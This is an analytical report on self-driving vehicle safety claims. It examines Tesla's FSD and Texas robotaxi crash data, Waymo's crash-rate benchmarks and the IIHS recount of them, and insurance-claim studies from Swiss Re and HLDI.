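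Motorhead argues that crashes are now growing faster than mileage. The newsletter counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026, including 414 away from highways, which is almost three times as many as a year earlier. It notes that the share of FSD miles driven away from highways has risen from 36 to 42 percent since November 2025. At 2025 crash rates, that shift would raise the overall rate by about 7 percent without FSD driving any worse. A proper test of Motorhead's claim would need crash rates for each type of road, which the airbag totals do not provide.

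### The Texas robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis began with a human safety monitor in each car. Tesla started removing the monitors on January 22, 2026, and expanded the service to Dallas and Houston in April. Musk had predicted that the service would reach half the US population by the end of 2025, but Austin officials counted about 50 of the cars in their city in spring 2026.

For almost a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles to withhold every crash narrative from the public. It told NHTSA that the narratives were confidential business information and argued that releasing them would harm it financially. In May 2026 it refiled its reports without the redactions, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* set out all the narratives from July 2025 to March 2026.

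Tesla's robotaxis were moving at 9 mph or less in 14 of the 17 crashes. In eight, another road user hit the robotaxi, usually while it was stationary. A city bus scraped one car with its bicycle rack, and a pedicab clipped another's mirror at a red light. In one other crash, a dog ran into the road. In the remaining eight, the Tesla hit something, including a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole and a parked tow truck. Electrek concluded that most of the crashes were not the software's fault, which is right excluding the two in which a remote operator was driving. Two people suffered minor injuries, and one of them went to hospital after an SUV hit the robotaxi from behind.

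Withholding the crash narratives probably hurt Tesla, since they make its record look better than the totals did. The narratives also show that some cars crashed while remote operators were driving them. In July 2025 a car would not move forward, so a remote operator took control and drove it over a curb and into a metal fence. In January 2026 another operator drove into a construction barricade. A third operator hit a tree stump in Houston in May while trying to get a car out of a dead-end road, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*.

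By November, Motorhead had found five such crashes. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself before the operator took over. Tesla reported all five to NHTSA with the automated system listed as "verified engaged", and in two of them only the narrative showed that a person was driving. Anyone counting crashes from the data fields alone would therefore attribute human mistakes to the software.

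Remote driving matters more for Tesla's claim to run a driverless service than for its crash rate. A Level 4 system should be able to bring itself to a safe stop without human help. Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that its remote staff advise the software but have not driven the cars. Motorhead found no crashes under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Electrek observed that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports had ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out interventions that go well. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over, so outsiders can't calculate how risky remote driving is.

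### The claim that robotaxis are four times worse

In early 2026, critics of Tesla circulated a calculation that its robotaxis crashed about four times as often as human drivers. It was based on 14 reported crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles. If that is four times the human rate, human drivers crash about once every 230,000 miles.

The calculation has the same flaw as Tesla's, in the opposite direction, because it compares every reported contact with a human benchmark that counted only harder collisions. If the 22 percent that IIHS judged police-reportable is a fair guide, about three of the 14 contacts would count. That is 3.8 per million miles, compared with 3.3 crashed vehicles per million in national police records. But with a count of three, the true rate under the Poisson model could be anywhere from 0.8 to 11, so the robotaxis could have been much safer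 than human drivers or several times more dangerous.

The figure of 800,000 miles was an outside estimate, because Tesla had not published the mileage. Austin's streets probably produce more crashes per mile than the national average, so a fair benchmark would allow for more crashes per mile. But most of this driving took place with a safety monitor in the car, who may have prevented crashes that the software would have caused on its own.

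The more recent totals are larger but still too small to settle how the robotaxis compare with human drivers. Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes between July 2025 and September 2026. Of these, 24 happened with nobody supervising from inside the car, over nearly 2 million miles, and one of those 24 sent someone to hospital. Applying the IIHS share again leaves about five police-reportable crashes among the 24, or 2.5 per million miles, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 5.8. These numbers don't support Motorhead's headline that the robotaxis have become less safe than humans, or a claim that they are safer.

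Driverless crashes rose from an average of three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. A jump from an average of three to nine would rarely happen by chance alone, but a growing fleet could explain it. Monthly mileage from Tesla would show whether it does.

### How officials responded

No US agency has publicly assessed whether Tesla's multiples are accurate. When Reuters asked NHTSA about them, the agency referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising. The FTC declined to comment and has taken no enforcement action against Tesla.

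In their June 2026 letter, published by Markey's office, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated the claims that Tesla's system was seven or ten times safer, or requested the data behind them. They asked for a reply by July 6. They also wanted companies to disclose the data and methods behind any public safety claim. NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data* (2026). The agency does not appear to have published an answer.

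The senators asked why NHTSA let Tesla redact all details of its crashes. That complaint was partly out of date, because Tesla had released the robotaxi crash narratives the month before. It still applied to FSD and Autopilot in customers' cars, because those crash records remained redacted in November.

California went further, but its case concerned Tesla's marketing language rather than its crash statistics. In December 2025 a judge ruled that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively, according to a CNBC report that the senators cited. Tesla then dropped its Autopilot marketing to avoid a suspension in the state, according to the stock-market news item *Tesla's FSD Logs 8.2B Miles with 7x Fewer Collisions*.

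Tesla had meanwhile used its statistics to seek approval in Europe. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that in November 2024 Tesla sent RDW, the Dutch authority, a link to its safety report and wrote that more use of FSD "leads to safer roads". RDW approved FSD on April 10, 2026. Soon afterward, a Tesla policy manager emailed Swedish regulators a presentation claiming that cars on FSD went more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. The presentation also included the claim about 32,000 lives.

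RDW said it does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics and had run its own tests on tracks and public roads. The Dutch transport minister also denied that RDW had based its decision on Tesla's statistics, according to Ground News' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*. RDW would not say whether it had assessed the American crash figures. If Tesla's account of the dossier is accurate, RDW helped check some of those figures, but they were the more careful comparisons between Teslas, not the sevenfold claim.

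An investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency declined to discuss Tesla's data but said that regulators there "look beyond headline figures". In Norway, Tesla owners wrote to the road authority quoting the company's safety report. An official replied that the figures were Tesla's own and hard to reconcile with official accident statistics. A Greek regulator was more receptive and cited data from across the Atlantic that showed a very significant drop in accidents, but the Greek transport ministry would not say whether the data came from Tesla. Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, suggested that Tesla give its data to a university for independent verification.

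EU-wide approval of FSD requires the support of 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the population. France rejected FSD in its current form in July 2026, while Sweden and Finland have raised concerns. The EU postponed a meeting on the question to December 15, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), and a vote may take place then. In Europe, Tesla now calls the product Tesla Assisted Driving instead of Full Self-Driving, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

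## Waymo: its crash-rate comparison and the Insurance Institute's recount

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and a list of the crashes behind its safety figures, so outsiders can check its claims more thoroughly than those of Tesla, Uber or Cruise. Its current claim is that over 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death. In July 2026 IIHS, the insurers' research body, published its own comparison for an earlier period and found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68 percent below the human rate.

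### From 7 million miles to 271 million

In December 2023 Waymo (2023) announced 85 percent fewer injury crashes and 57 percent fewer police-reported crashes than human benchmarks over its first 7 million rider-only miles. The journal version of the research, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), reported reductions of 80 and 55 percent. It gave Waymo 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, up from 0.41 in the earlier version. Over 7.14 million miles, that is about four crashes instead of three. Because there were so few crashes, the 95 percent range for the 80 percent figure was wide, from 44 to 96 percent.

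The paper also shows why Waymo now bases its safety claims on injuries and airbag deployments rather than on all crashes. In San Francisco, its cars had 34 reportable collisions in 1.76 million miles, 29 of them while the car was in traffic rather than parked. Waymo's rate was 57 percent higher than the human rate when the 29 collisions in traffic were compared with police data corrected for unreported crashes, but 70 percent lower when all 34 were compared with the ride-hail study that Cruise had used. In about half of Waymo's collisions in traffic across all cities, neither vehicle's speed changed by more than 1 mph, and nobody knows how often human drivers have collisions that minor.

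Outside researchers had the same problem. Cummings concluded in 2024 that Waymo's cars crashed four times as often as human drivers. Kusano and colleagues correctly objected that this compared every reportable contact by a Waymo with only the human crashes reported to police. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo with human Uber drivers in San Francisco and found 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 15.5 for the Uber drivers. The comparison covered just under a million Waymo miles, so the gap amounts to one or two crashes, and it is unclear how minor a crash the Uber figures include.

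Kusano and colleagues followed up with *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles through January 2025. By then Waymo had enough miles to show a statistically significant reduction in serious injuries. Of the eleven crash types studied, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction, 96 percent (range 87 to 99 percent). Waymo was not significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven.

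By March 2026 the total had passed 220 million miles, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported 94 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death and 82 percent fewer with any injury. The 94 percent figure rose to 95 percent with data through June, and Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported the new figure in September.

The estimated reduction in injury crashes has barely changed since 2023, but it is now based on far more crashes. The earlier 80 percent figure compared four crashes with an expected 20. Waymo's latest percentages imply about 183 crashes compared with an expected 1,024, which gives a Poisson range of 79 to 85 percent for the reduction.

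### How Waymo calculates the benchmark

Waymo counts its own crashes from the SGO reports it must file with NHTSA. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was properly parked, because police data on human drivers leave out such vehicles too. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it also leaves out any crash in which a Waymo swerves and makes two other cars collide without being hit itself.

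To estimate the crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco, for example, researchers start with police-reported crashes and state mileage estimates for the county, counting only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. For 2022, this gives 3.98 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles.

Next, Waymo adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive. It divides each city into small cells and weights each cell's human crash rate by the cell's share of Waymo's miles. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 3. If Waymo splits its miles evenly between the two areas, its benchmark is 4, the rate human drivers would have if they drove where Waymo does.

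Finally, Waymo divides the benchmark rate by 0.68 to correct for the 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Its current San Francisco benchmark is 6.71, or about 4.56 without this correction. For all cities combined, Waymo's rate is 0.67 and the benchmark is 3.77, a reduction of 82 percent. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74 percent.

The correction for underreporting is the least certain step, because it comes from national estimates and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place. But it adds only eight percentage points, and Waymo gets the same 82 percent with no correction for crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed (about 80 crashes against 437).

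### Three serious crashes against 58

Waymo asks the police for their report on any crash in which someone alleged a serious injury or death. It counts the crash as a serious-injury crash if the police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury.

Waymo says its cars have had 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have, a 94.82 percent reduction. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives 58 expected crashes for human drivers, so Waymo's cars had three. The city figures imply that two happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, with none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

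A count of three could easily have been two or five. The 95 percent range for the fleet's average runs from 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes over this distance. Under the Poisson model, a fleet with the lower average has a 2.5 percent chance of three or more crashes, and a fleet with the higher average has a 2.5 percent chance of three or fewer. Dividing the two averages by 58 gives 1 and 15 percent, so the 95 percent range for the reduction is 85 to 99 percent.

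This range allows for chance but not for mistakes in the count or the benchmark. If Waymo can't get a police report by the time it publishes, it marks the crash as unknown. If three of the unknowns were also serious crashes, the reduction would be 90 percent. The benchmark also depends heavily on San Francisco, which contributes about 33 of the 58 expected crashes. This is because Waymo puts the human rate there at 0.39 per million miles, compared with 0.15 in Los Angeles. If the San Francisco rate were as low as the one in Los Angeles, the expected total would fall to 38, and Waymo's three crashes would be a 92 percent reduction. The 95 percent figure could therefore be off by several points, but it would take a much larger error to bring it below 80 percent.

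### The IIHS recount

In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by counting only the automated-vehicle crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported, rather than by raising the human crash rate.

The researchers began with 1,692 SGO records from July 2021 to December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents from several companies. They then cut these to 736 by removing incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a human was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car.

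Three reviewers read the company's account of each of the 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its sides. At least two had to agree on the final coding, and they discussed the remaining cases until they did. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both, or 22 percent of the total.

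Waymo, the only company with published mileage, had 64 of these crashes in 49.96 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 901,525 in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a range of 60 to 75 percent.

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was skeptical and pointed out that automated-vehicle crash data are much harder to sort through than human-driver data. The result depends on which crashes the researchers screened out. Before screening, driverless Waymos had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83 percent more than the human rate. The researchers left out 308 of those crashes. Waymo would have matched the human rate with 203 police-reportable crashes, which would mean that 139 of the 308 were wrongly rejected.

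An error that large is unlikely, but Teoh and colleagues may have rejected some crashes that belonged in the count. The SGO data record police involvement in 16 percent of the crashes they rejected, 42 percent of the maybes and 68 percent of the definite ones. They suggest that their method therefore counted too many crashes, if anything. But 16 percent of the 577 rejected crashes is about 92, and the three groups together include about 180 crashes with police involvement, against the 159 that they counted. If the same percentages hold for driverless Waymos, about 83 of their crashes involved the police, and the reduction is 59 percent.

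*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar test to the SGO accounts. On a comparable set of crashes, the model classified 26.8 percent as definitely or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6 percent at IIHS. Increasing Waymo's 64 crashes in that proportion gives 79, which would make the reduction 61 percent. Counting only the 25 driverless Waymo crashes that the IIHS researchers classified as definitely reportable would raise the reduction to 88 percent.

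The results vary considerably by city. The last two columns compare only injury crashes, using the IIHS counts through 2024 and Waymo's current table.

| | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference, all crashes | Difference, injury crashes (IIHS) | Difference, injury crashes (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −82% | −71% |
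| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −76% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −78% | −65% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | no Waymo injuries | −84% |
| All four (IIHS) or five (Waymo) | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −81% | −82% |

The Austin figure is based on only two crashes, so Waymo's rate there could plausibly have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. In San Francisco, where Waymo had 25 crashes, the plausible range is about 4 to 58 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, so the improvement is only just statistically significant.

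Phoenix supplied more than half of Waymo's miles but less than half of the human miles. This difference could also have distorted the total, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city only changes the overall reduction from 68 percent to 67.

### Why San Francisco looks so different

In San Francisco, IIHS found 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo's table shows 90 percent fewer injury crashes. Much of the gap arises because the IIHS figure includes crashes without injuries. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS data show a 76 percent reduction.

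Waymo does better on injuries in San Francisco partly because police in California record relatively few minor crashes. Someone was hurt in 53 percent of the human crashes in the San Francisco data, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix. The IIHS researchers kept Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would report, rather than those that San Francisco drivers usually report, so the Waymo data include minor crashes of a kind that often goes unrecorded when a human is driving.

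The rest of the gap comes mostly from the benchmark. Waymo drove roughly within San Francisco County during the study period, but IIHS used the whole urbanized area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding places, because it is simple to define and county mileage would have required further assumptions. The table shows how much the choice of area affects the comparison, using Waymo's own current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco.

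| Human benchmark for San Francisco | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS, whole urbanized area | 1.28 | 48% |
| County police data, 2022 | 3.98 | 83% |
| Waymo's weighted benchmark, before correction | 4.56 | 85% |
| Waymo's weighted benchmark, after correction | 6.71 | 90% |

The first row is unfair to Waymo because Waymo's rate includes every alleged injury, while the benchmark includes only those that police recorded. IIHS avoided this by dropping crashes in which, for example, someone complained of pain but left the scene. Even so, switching from the urbanized area to the county adds 35 points, while weighting by location and correcting for unreported crashes, the two steps that sound most like adjustments in Waymo's favor, together add only seven.

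The county better matches where Waymo was driving. Kusano and colleagues put the county's rate for all police-reported crashes at 5.86 per million miles, well over twice the 2.40 that IIHS used. Against that rate, the 25 crashes IIHS counted would be a 73 percent reduction, close to the 71 percent that Kusano and colleagues found in San Francisco with their own count of police-reported crashes. The 35 percent figure is therefore probably too low.

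The mileage figure for human drivers is uncertain too. The federal mileage estimate for the San Francisco area rose by 29 percent between 2023 and 2024, while recorded crashes fell by 4 percent. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in how the state reports mileage, but say the problem doesn't affect their overall conclusions.

The different study periods explain little of the gap. More than four-fifths of Waymo's miles came after the IIHS study ended, so better software could in principle account for some of it. But Waymo's own method already showed 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco in 2023, although that figure is based on a single crash.

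The two estimates of the overall reduction in injury crashes, 81 and 82 percent, are so close partly by luck. Waymo's method produces injury crash rates about two and a half times as high as the IIHS method does, both for Waymo's cars and for human drivers. The rate for Waymo's cars is higher because its method counts milder injuries, and the human rate is higher because of the county data, the weighting and the correction. These differences cancel out in the total but not in each city. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the IIHS data are more favorable to Waymo than Waymo's own table. The reduction ranges from 65 to 90 percent across three cities and two methods, and that range is a better guide to the uncertainty than the one-point difference between the totals.

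### How independent the recount is

IIHS paid for the study, chose the benchmark and decided which crashes counted, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the accounts of its crashes. Two of the three researchers, Teoh and Kidd, had worked with Waymo employees to write the RAVE checklist of recommended practices for such studies. David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, endorses Waymo's openness on the company's safety page. These ties are a reason to look for other checks, although the insurers who fund IIHS lose money if they underestimate how often a car crashes.

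Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage about threefold to produce this result. Its 64 crashes would match the human rate only if its cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million. Waymo also reports driverless miles to the California Public Utilities Commission, and Chen and Shladover used those filings. These figures also come from Waymo, but a company takes a larger risk by giving false figures to a regulator than by putting them on a website.

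The crash accounts are a weaker point. Nearly all the accounts in the SGO data were partly redacted, and companies had blacked out some completely. Jang found that the accounts also omit facts the same companies had entered elsewhere on the form. The language model labeled 17.9 percent of crashes with an airbag deployment and 7.5 percent of those with an injury as not reportable because the written account didn't mention the deployment or injury. IIHS guarded against missing airbag deployments by checking the separate airbag entry and counting every crash that had one.

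The accounts can also bias a reader's view of who hit whom. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other party. The model, given only the company's account, classified seven of them that way, although it was instructed to judge by the contact alone. Human readers may be less swayed, but the IIHS researchers relied on the same kind of account to decide which vehicle had contributed most to a crash. Their finding that Waymo's driverless cars were, or may have been, the primary contributor in only 10 of 64 crashes is therefore less certain than the total of 64.

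Jang's main analysis does not use the mileage and relies only partly on the companies' wording. It compares the mix of crash types among automated cars with the mix in a national sample of police-reported human crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes, at 23 to 46 percent of the human share, depending on which crashes Jang counted as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, the share was 19 to 56 percent of the human share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car was in front about eight times as often as it was behind, whereas human drivers are equally often in either position.

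The mix of crash types can't show that the total is lower, because a fleet that other drivers often hit would also have a small share of single-vehicle crashes. Jang's result is useful because it fits the mileage-based studies. IIHS found 85 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile, and Waymo's current data show 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. However, Jang's finding about turns depends on how the language model classified the accounts, and it didn't hold in every check that avoided the model.

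The rear-end figures also bear on a common complaint that robotaxis brake abruptly and cause other drivers to hit them. IIHS found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40 percent less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, but the estimate rests on 13 crashes and its uncertainty range runs from 65 percent less to 3 percent more. In Waymo's own data, 88 of its 183 injury crashes were rear-end crashes, compared with an expected 169 rear-end injury crashes for human drivers over the same distance. This reduction is much smaller than for other crash types, so abrupt braking may still cause some of the rear-end crashes.

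The two sources seem to disagree only about cyclists. IIHS counted three crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than for human drivers, while Waymo reports 86 percent fewer crashes that injure cyclists. Because the IIHS rate rests on only three crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60 percent below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's figure is stronger evidence because it compares nine crashes with 65 at the human rate, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it with comparable numbers.

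The technology newsletter Understanding AI's article *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reviewed Waymo's data for Phoenix and San Francisco up to the end of 2024. It reported 13 airbag crashes against an expected 78, but the expected number came from Waymo. Carol Flannagan, who led the ride-hail study that Cruise used, has praised Waymo's methods and the consistency of its results across cities. Waymo published her remarks in an update, and she is another co-author of the RAVE checklist. Insurers' claims data provide a separate test because they don't depend on SGO reports.

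### Deaths, freeways and the average driver

Skeptics of robotaxi statistics, including Koopman and the transport writer David Zipper, question how well the comparison covers deaths and freeway driving, and whether all human drivers are the right benchmark.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes. It says it hasn't driven far enough in its cities for a statistically significant result and will add the category later. In the IIHS data, human drivers in the four areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six in 271.3 million miles. By its own count, it has had three serious crashes, a category that includes fatal ones, so at most three were fatal. If all three were, its long-run average could still be as high as 8.8 over this distance, and Waymo could not claim to be safer than human drivers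 on deaths. If none were, that would be strong evidence that it is safer, because a fleet that averages six fatal crashes over this distance has only a 0.25 percent chance of having none.

Waymo also argues that its cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and distraction, and it cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The simulation supports the expectation that deaths will fall along with injuries, but Waymo ran it, and a reconstruction of human crashes can't include new kinds of crashes that the software might cause.

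The objection about freeways is correct, but the comparison is still fair because Waymo and IIHS both excluded freeways from the human crashes and mileage, so they compared city driving with city driving. Freeways account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in these areas. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to analyze and will report them separately once it has enough. Until then, its percentages don't apply to freeway trips, and they will cover a smaller share of its service as it drives more on freeways.

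The comparison is with an average human driver, not a sober and attentive one, as Electrek stressed in its report on the IIHS study. Waymo chose that benchmark to measure its effect on the status quo, but its internal testing also compares its software with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate and chose the average driver because the data are available.

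A stricter benchmark that left out impaired and distracted drivers would shrink Waymo's advantage, by an amount that depends on how many crashes those drivers cause. If they caused half of all human injury crashes in very few miles, Waymo's reduction would fall from 82 to about 64 percent. For the reduction to disappear, they would have to cause 82 percent of injury crashes in almost no miles. Waymo is therefore probably safer than a typical sober, attentive driver too, though by a smaller and unknown margin.

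A less familiar objection is that robotaxis often drive between passengers with nobody inside to be hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Someone was hurt, or may have been, in six of those and in 15 of the 33 crashes with people on board. If the empty cars' crashes had led to injuries as often as the occupied cars' did, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, and the reduction would fall from 75 to 66 percent. The 75 percent figure is lower than the 81 percent in the table because it includes crashes in which the injuries are unknown. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference in how often automated and human-driven cars' crashes hurt someone.

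Waymo replies that its count includes people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Since airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes, empty cars can't explain most of the improvement. This is a good answer to the claim that the benefit isn't real, but it doesn't show that a passenger's own risk of injury has fallen by 82 percent. Calculating that risk would require the mileage of occupied cars, which Waymo doesn't publish.

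Waymo also reports a single crash rate for all its software versions. It says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes for each, and that recent driving makes up most of the total. Both points are true, but a new version could be considerably worse for a few weeks without noticeably changing an average over 271 million miles.

Kusano and colleagues, writing for Waymo, say that a low crash rate doesn't by itself establish that a system is free of unreasonable risk, and Teoh and colleagues, writing for IIHS, say much the same. Waymo decides whether to release software through a separate process, described in its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. A crash rate also leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

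## Insurance claims as a test of developers' figures

Insurers learn about crashes from people seeking compensation, so their records don't depend on police reports or on what a developer sends to NHTSA. If a driver hits another car, that car's owner can claim against the driver's liability insurance, and the insurer pays if it accepts that its customer was responsible. Unlike a crash report, a paid liability claim therefore shows that someone thought the loss worth pursuing and that an insurer accepted its customer's responsibility even though it had to pay.

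Insurance claims cover many small crashes that police never hear about, but they also have gaps. Drivers who settle a scraped bumper in cash make no claim. A company with a large fleet may cover small losses itself, so no outside insurer records them. The driver behind usually takes the blame for a rear-end crash, so a robotaxi that brakes too abruptly could cause many such crashes without adding much to its operator's liability claims.

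Crashes may also lead to claims at different rates for robotaxis and human drivers. A company can use a robotaxi's camera footage to defeat weak or fraudulent claims that an ordinary motorist would struggle to dispute, which would make the robotaxi look safer. But people may be quicker to claim against a rich company than against another individual, which would have the opposite effect.

The cost of claims is harder to interpret than their number. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organization, found that packages of crash-avoidance features on Mazdas cut claims by up to 39 percent but that the average cost of a claim rose, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026). Sensors are expensive to replace, and the features had prevented many of the cheapest crashes.

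### Swiss Re's studies of Waymo

Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, has worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims. Waymo (2023) announced the first, which covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix and found no bodily-injury claims. Human drivers would have about four such claims over that distance, at the rate of about one per million miles reported in the second study. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 2 percent chance of having no claims, so the result was good evidence that Waymo's fleet was safer but couldn't show by how much.

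The second study covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) gives the number of claims against its cars and the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human figure is based on Swiss Re's data on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

| | Property damage | Bodily injury |
|---|---|---|
| Claims against Waymo | 9 | 2 |
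| Expected for all human drivers | 78 | 26 |
| Waymo's reduction (95 percent range) | 88% (78 to 95%) | 92% (72 to 99%) |
| Expected for drivers of newer cars | about 64 | about 20 |
| Waymo's reduction (95 percent range) | 86% (73 to 94%) | 90% (64 to 99%) |

The expected claims for newer cars are calculated from Waymo's percentages. The ranges come from applying the Poisson model to Waymo's claims, with the benchmarks treated as exact.

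The newer cars were 2018 to 2021 models with features such as automatic emergency braking. They had roughly a fifth fewer claims than the average human-driven car, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of Waymo's advantage. This adds to the crash-rate studies, which compare Waymo with cars of every age. But Waymo's headline claim that it is safer than "even the most advanced human-driven vehicles" is overstated, because the benchmark was an average for cars that were already several years old.

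The benchmark may be slightly biased against Waymo, because private motor policies also cover trips on freeways, which are safer, while Waymo drove mostly on city streets.

The injury figure is the less certain of the two. Both injury claims against Waymo were still open when it announced the study, so its liability was not yet settled. Injured people can also take months or years to file a claim, and those hurt during the most recent miles had the least time to do so. With four more injury claims, the reduction would have been 77 percent.

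The low number of liability claims fits the IIHS recount, in which driverless Waymos were, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 police-reportable crashes in 50 million miles. That is 0.2 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.36 property-damage claims per million miles in the Swiss Re study. It makes sense that the claims rate is higher, since it includes milder crashes.

Waymo submitted the second study to a journal in 2024. Its safety page, with data through June 2026, still describes the study as "in peer review", and there appears to be no later edition. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on pricing robotaxi insurance, still relies on the results for 25.3 million miles. Waymo has now driven more than ten times as far. At the same claim rates, an update would include about 21 injury claims, which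 would narrow the range for the reduction to 88 to 95 percent.

### Separating emergency braking from lane centering

For Level 2 driver assistance, the best insurance evidence comes from HLDI, which collects claims from insurers covering 85 percent of private passenger vehicles in the United States. The main difficulty with this evidence is that carmakers usually sell lane centering, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane, together with automatic emergency braking. A car with both may have fewer claims only because of the braking.

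HLDI dealt with this by comparing cars of the same model with different sets of features. 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles than Rogues without them (IIHS, 2024). Adding adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, brought no further reduction, and neither did adding lane centering.

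For BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, warning and braking cut these claims by 13 percent, and the reduction was 25 percent for cars that also had adaptive cruise control. Lane centering again added no statistically significant reduction. The extra reduction with adaptive cruise control may have come from better emergency braking. According to Moore (2025), in *ADAS and Automated Driving*, BMW's emergency braking worked only up to 35 mph on cars without adaptive cruise control but at all speeds on cars with it.

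Claims data could easily miss a benefit from lane centering, because they don't record the type of road or whether the system was on. Moore calculates that a system limited to interstates could address only about 6 percent of US crashes and 7 percent of deaths. Even if it prevented all of those crashes, the total number of claims would barely change.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore looked at police reports for a benefit in the kinds of crashes that partial automation might prevent. Her study, *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), covered the same Nissans and BMWs in 17 states. The initial results suggested a benefit for Nissan. Rogues with lane centering had 62 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, while those with only warning and braking had 49 percent fewer.

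Cicchino found about the same extra reduction on slow roads, where lane centering often can't work, as on freeways, where drivers mostly use it. Something else about the cars or their owners must have caused the reduction, and headlights were a likely candidate. Rogues with lane centering were more likely to have better headlights, and on freeways they had 43 percent fewer lane-departure crashes in the dark but only 13 percent fewer in daylight.

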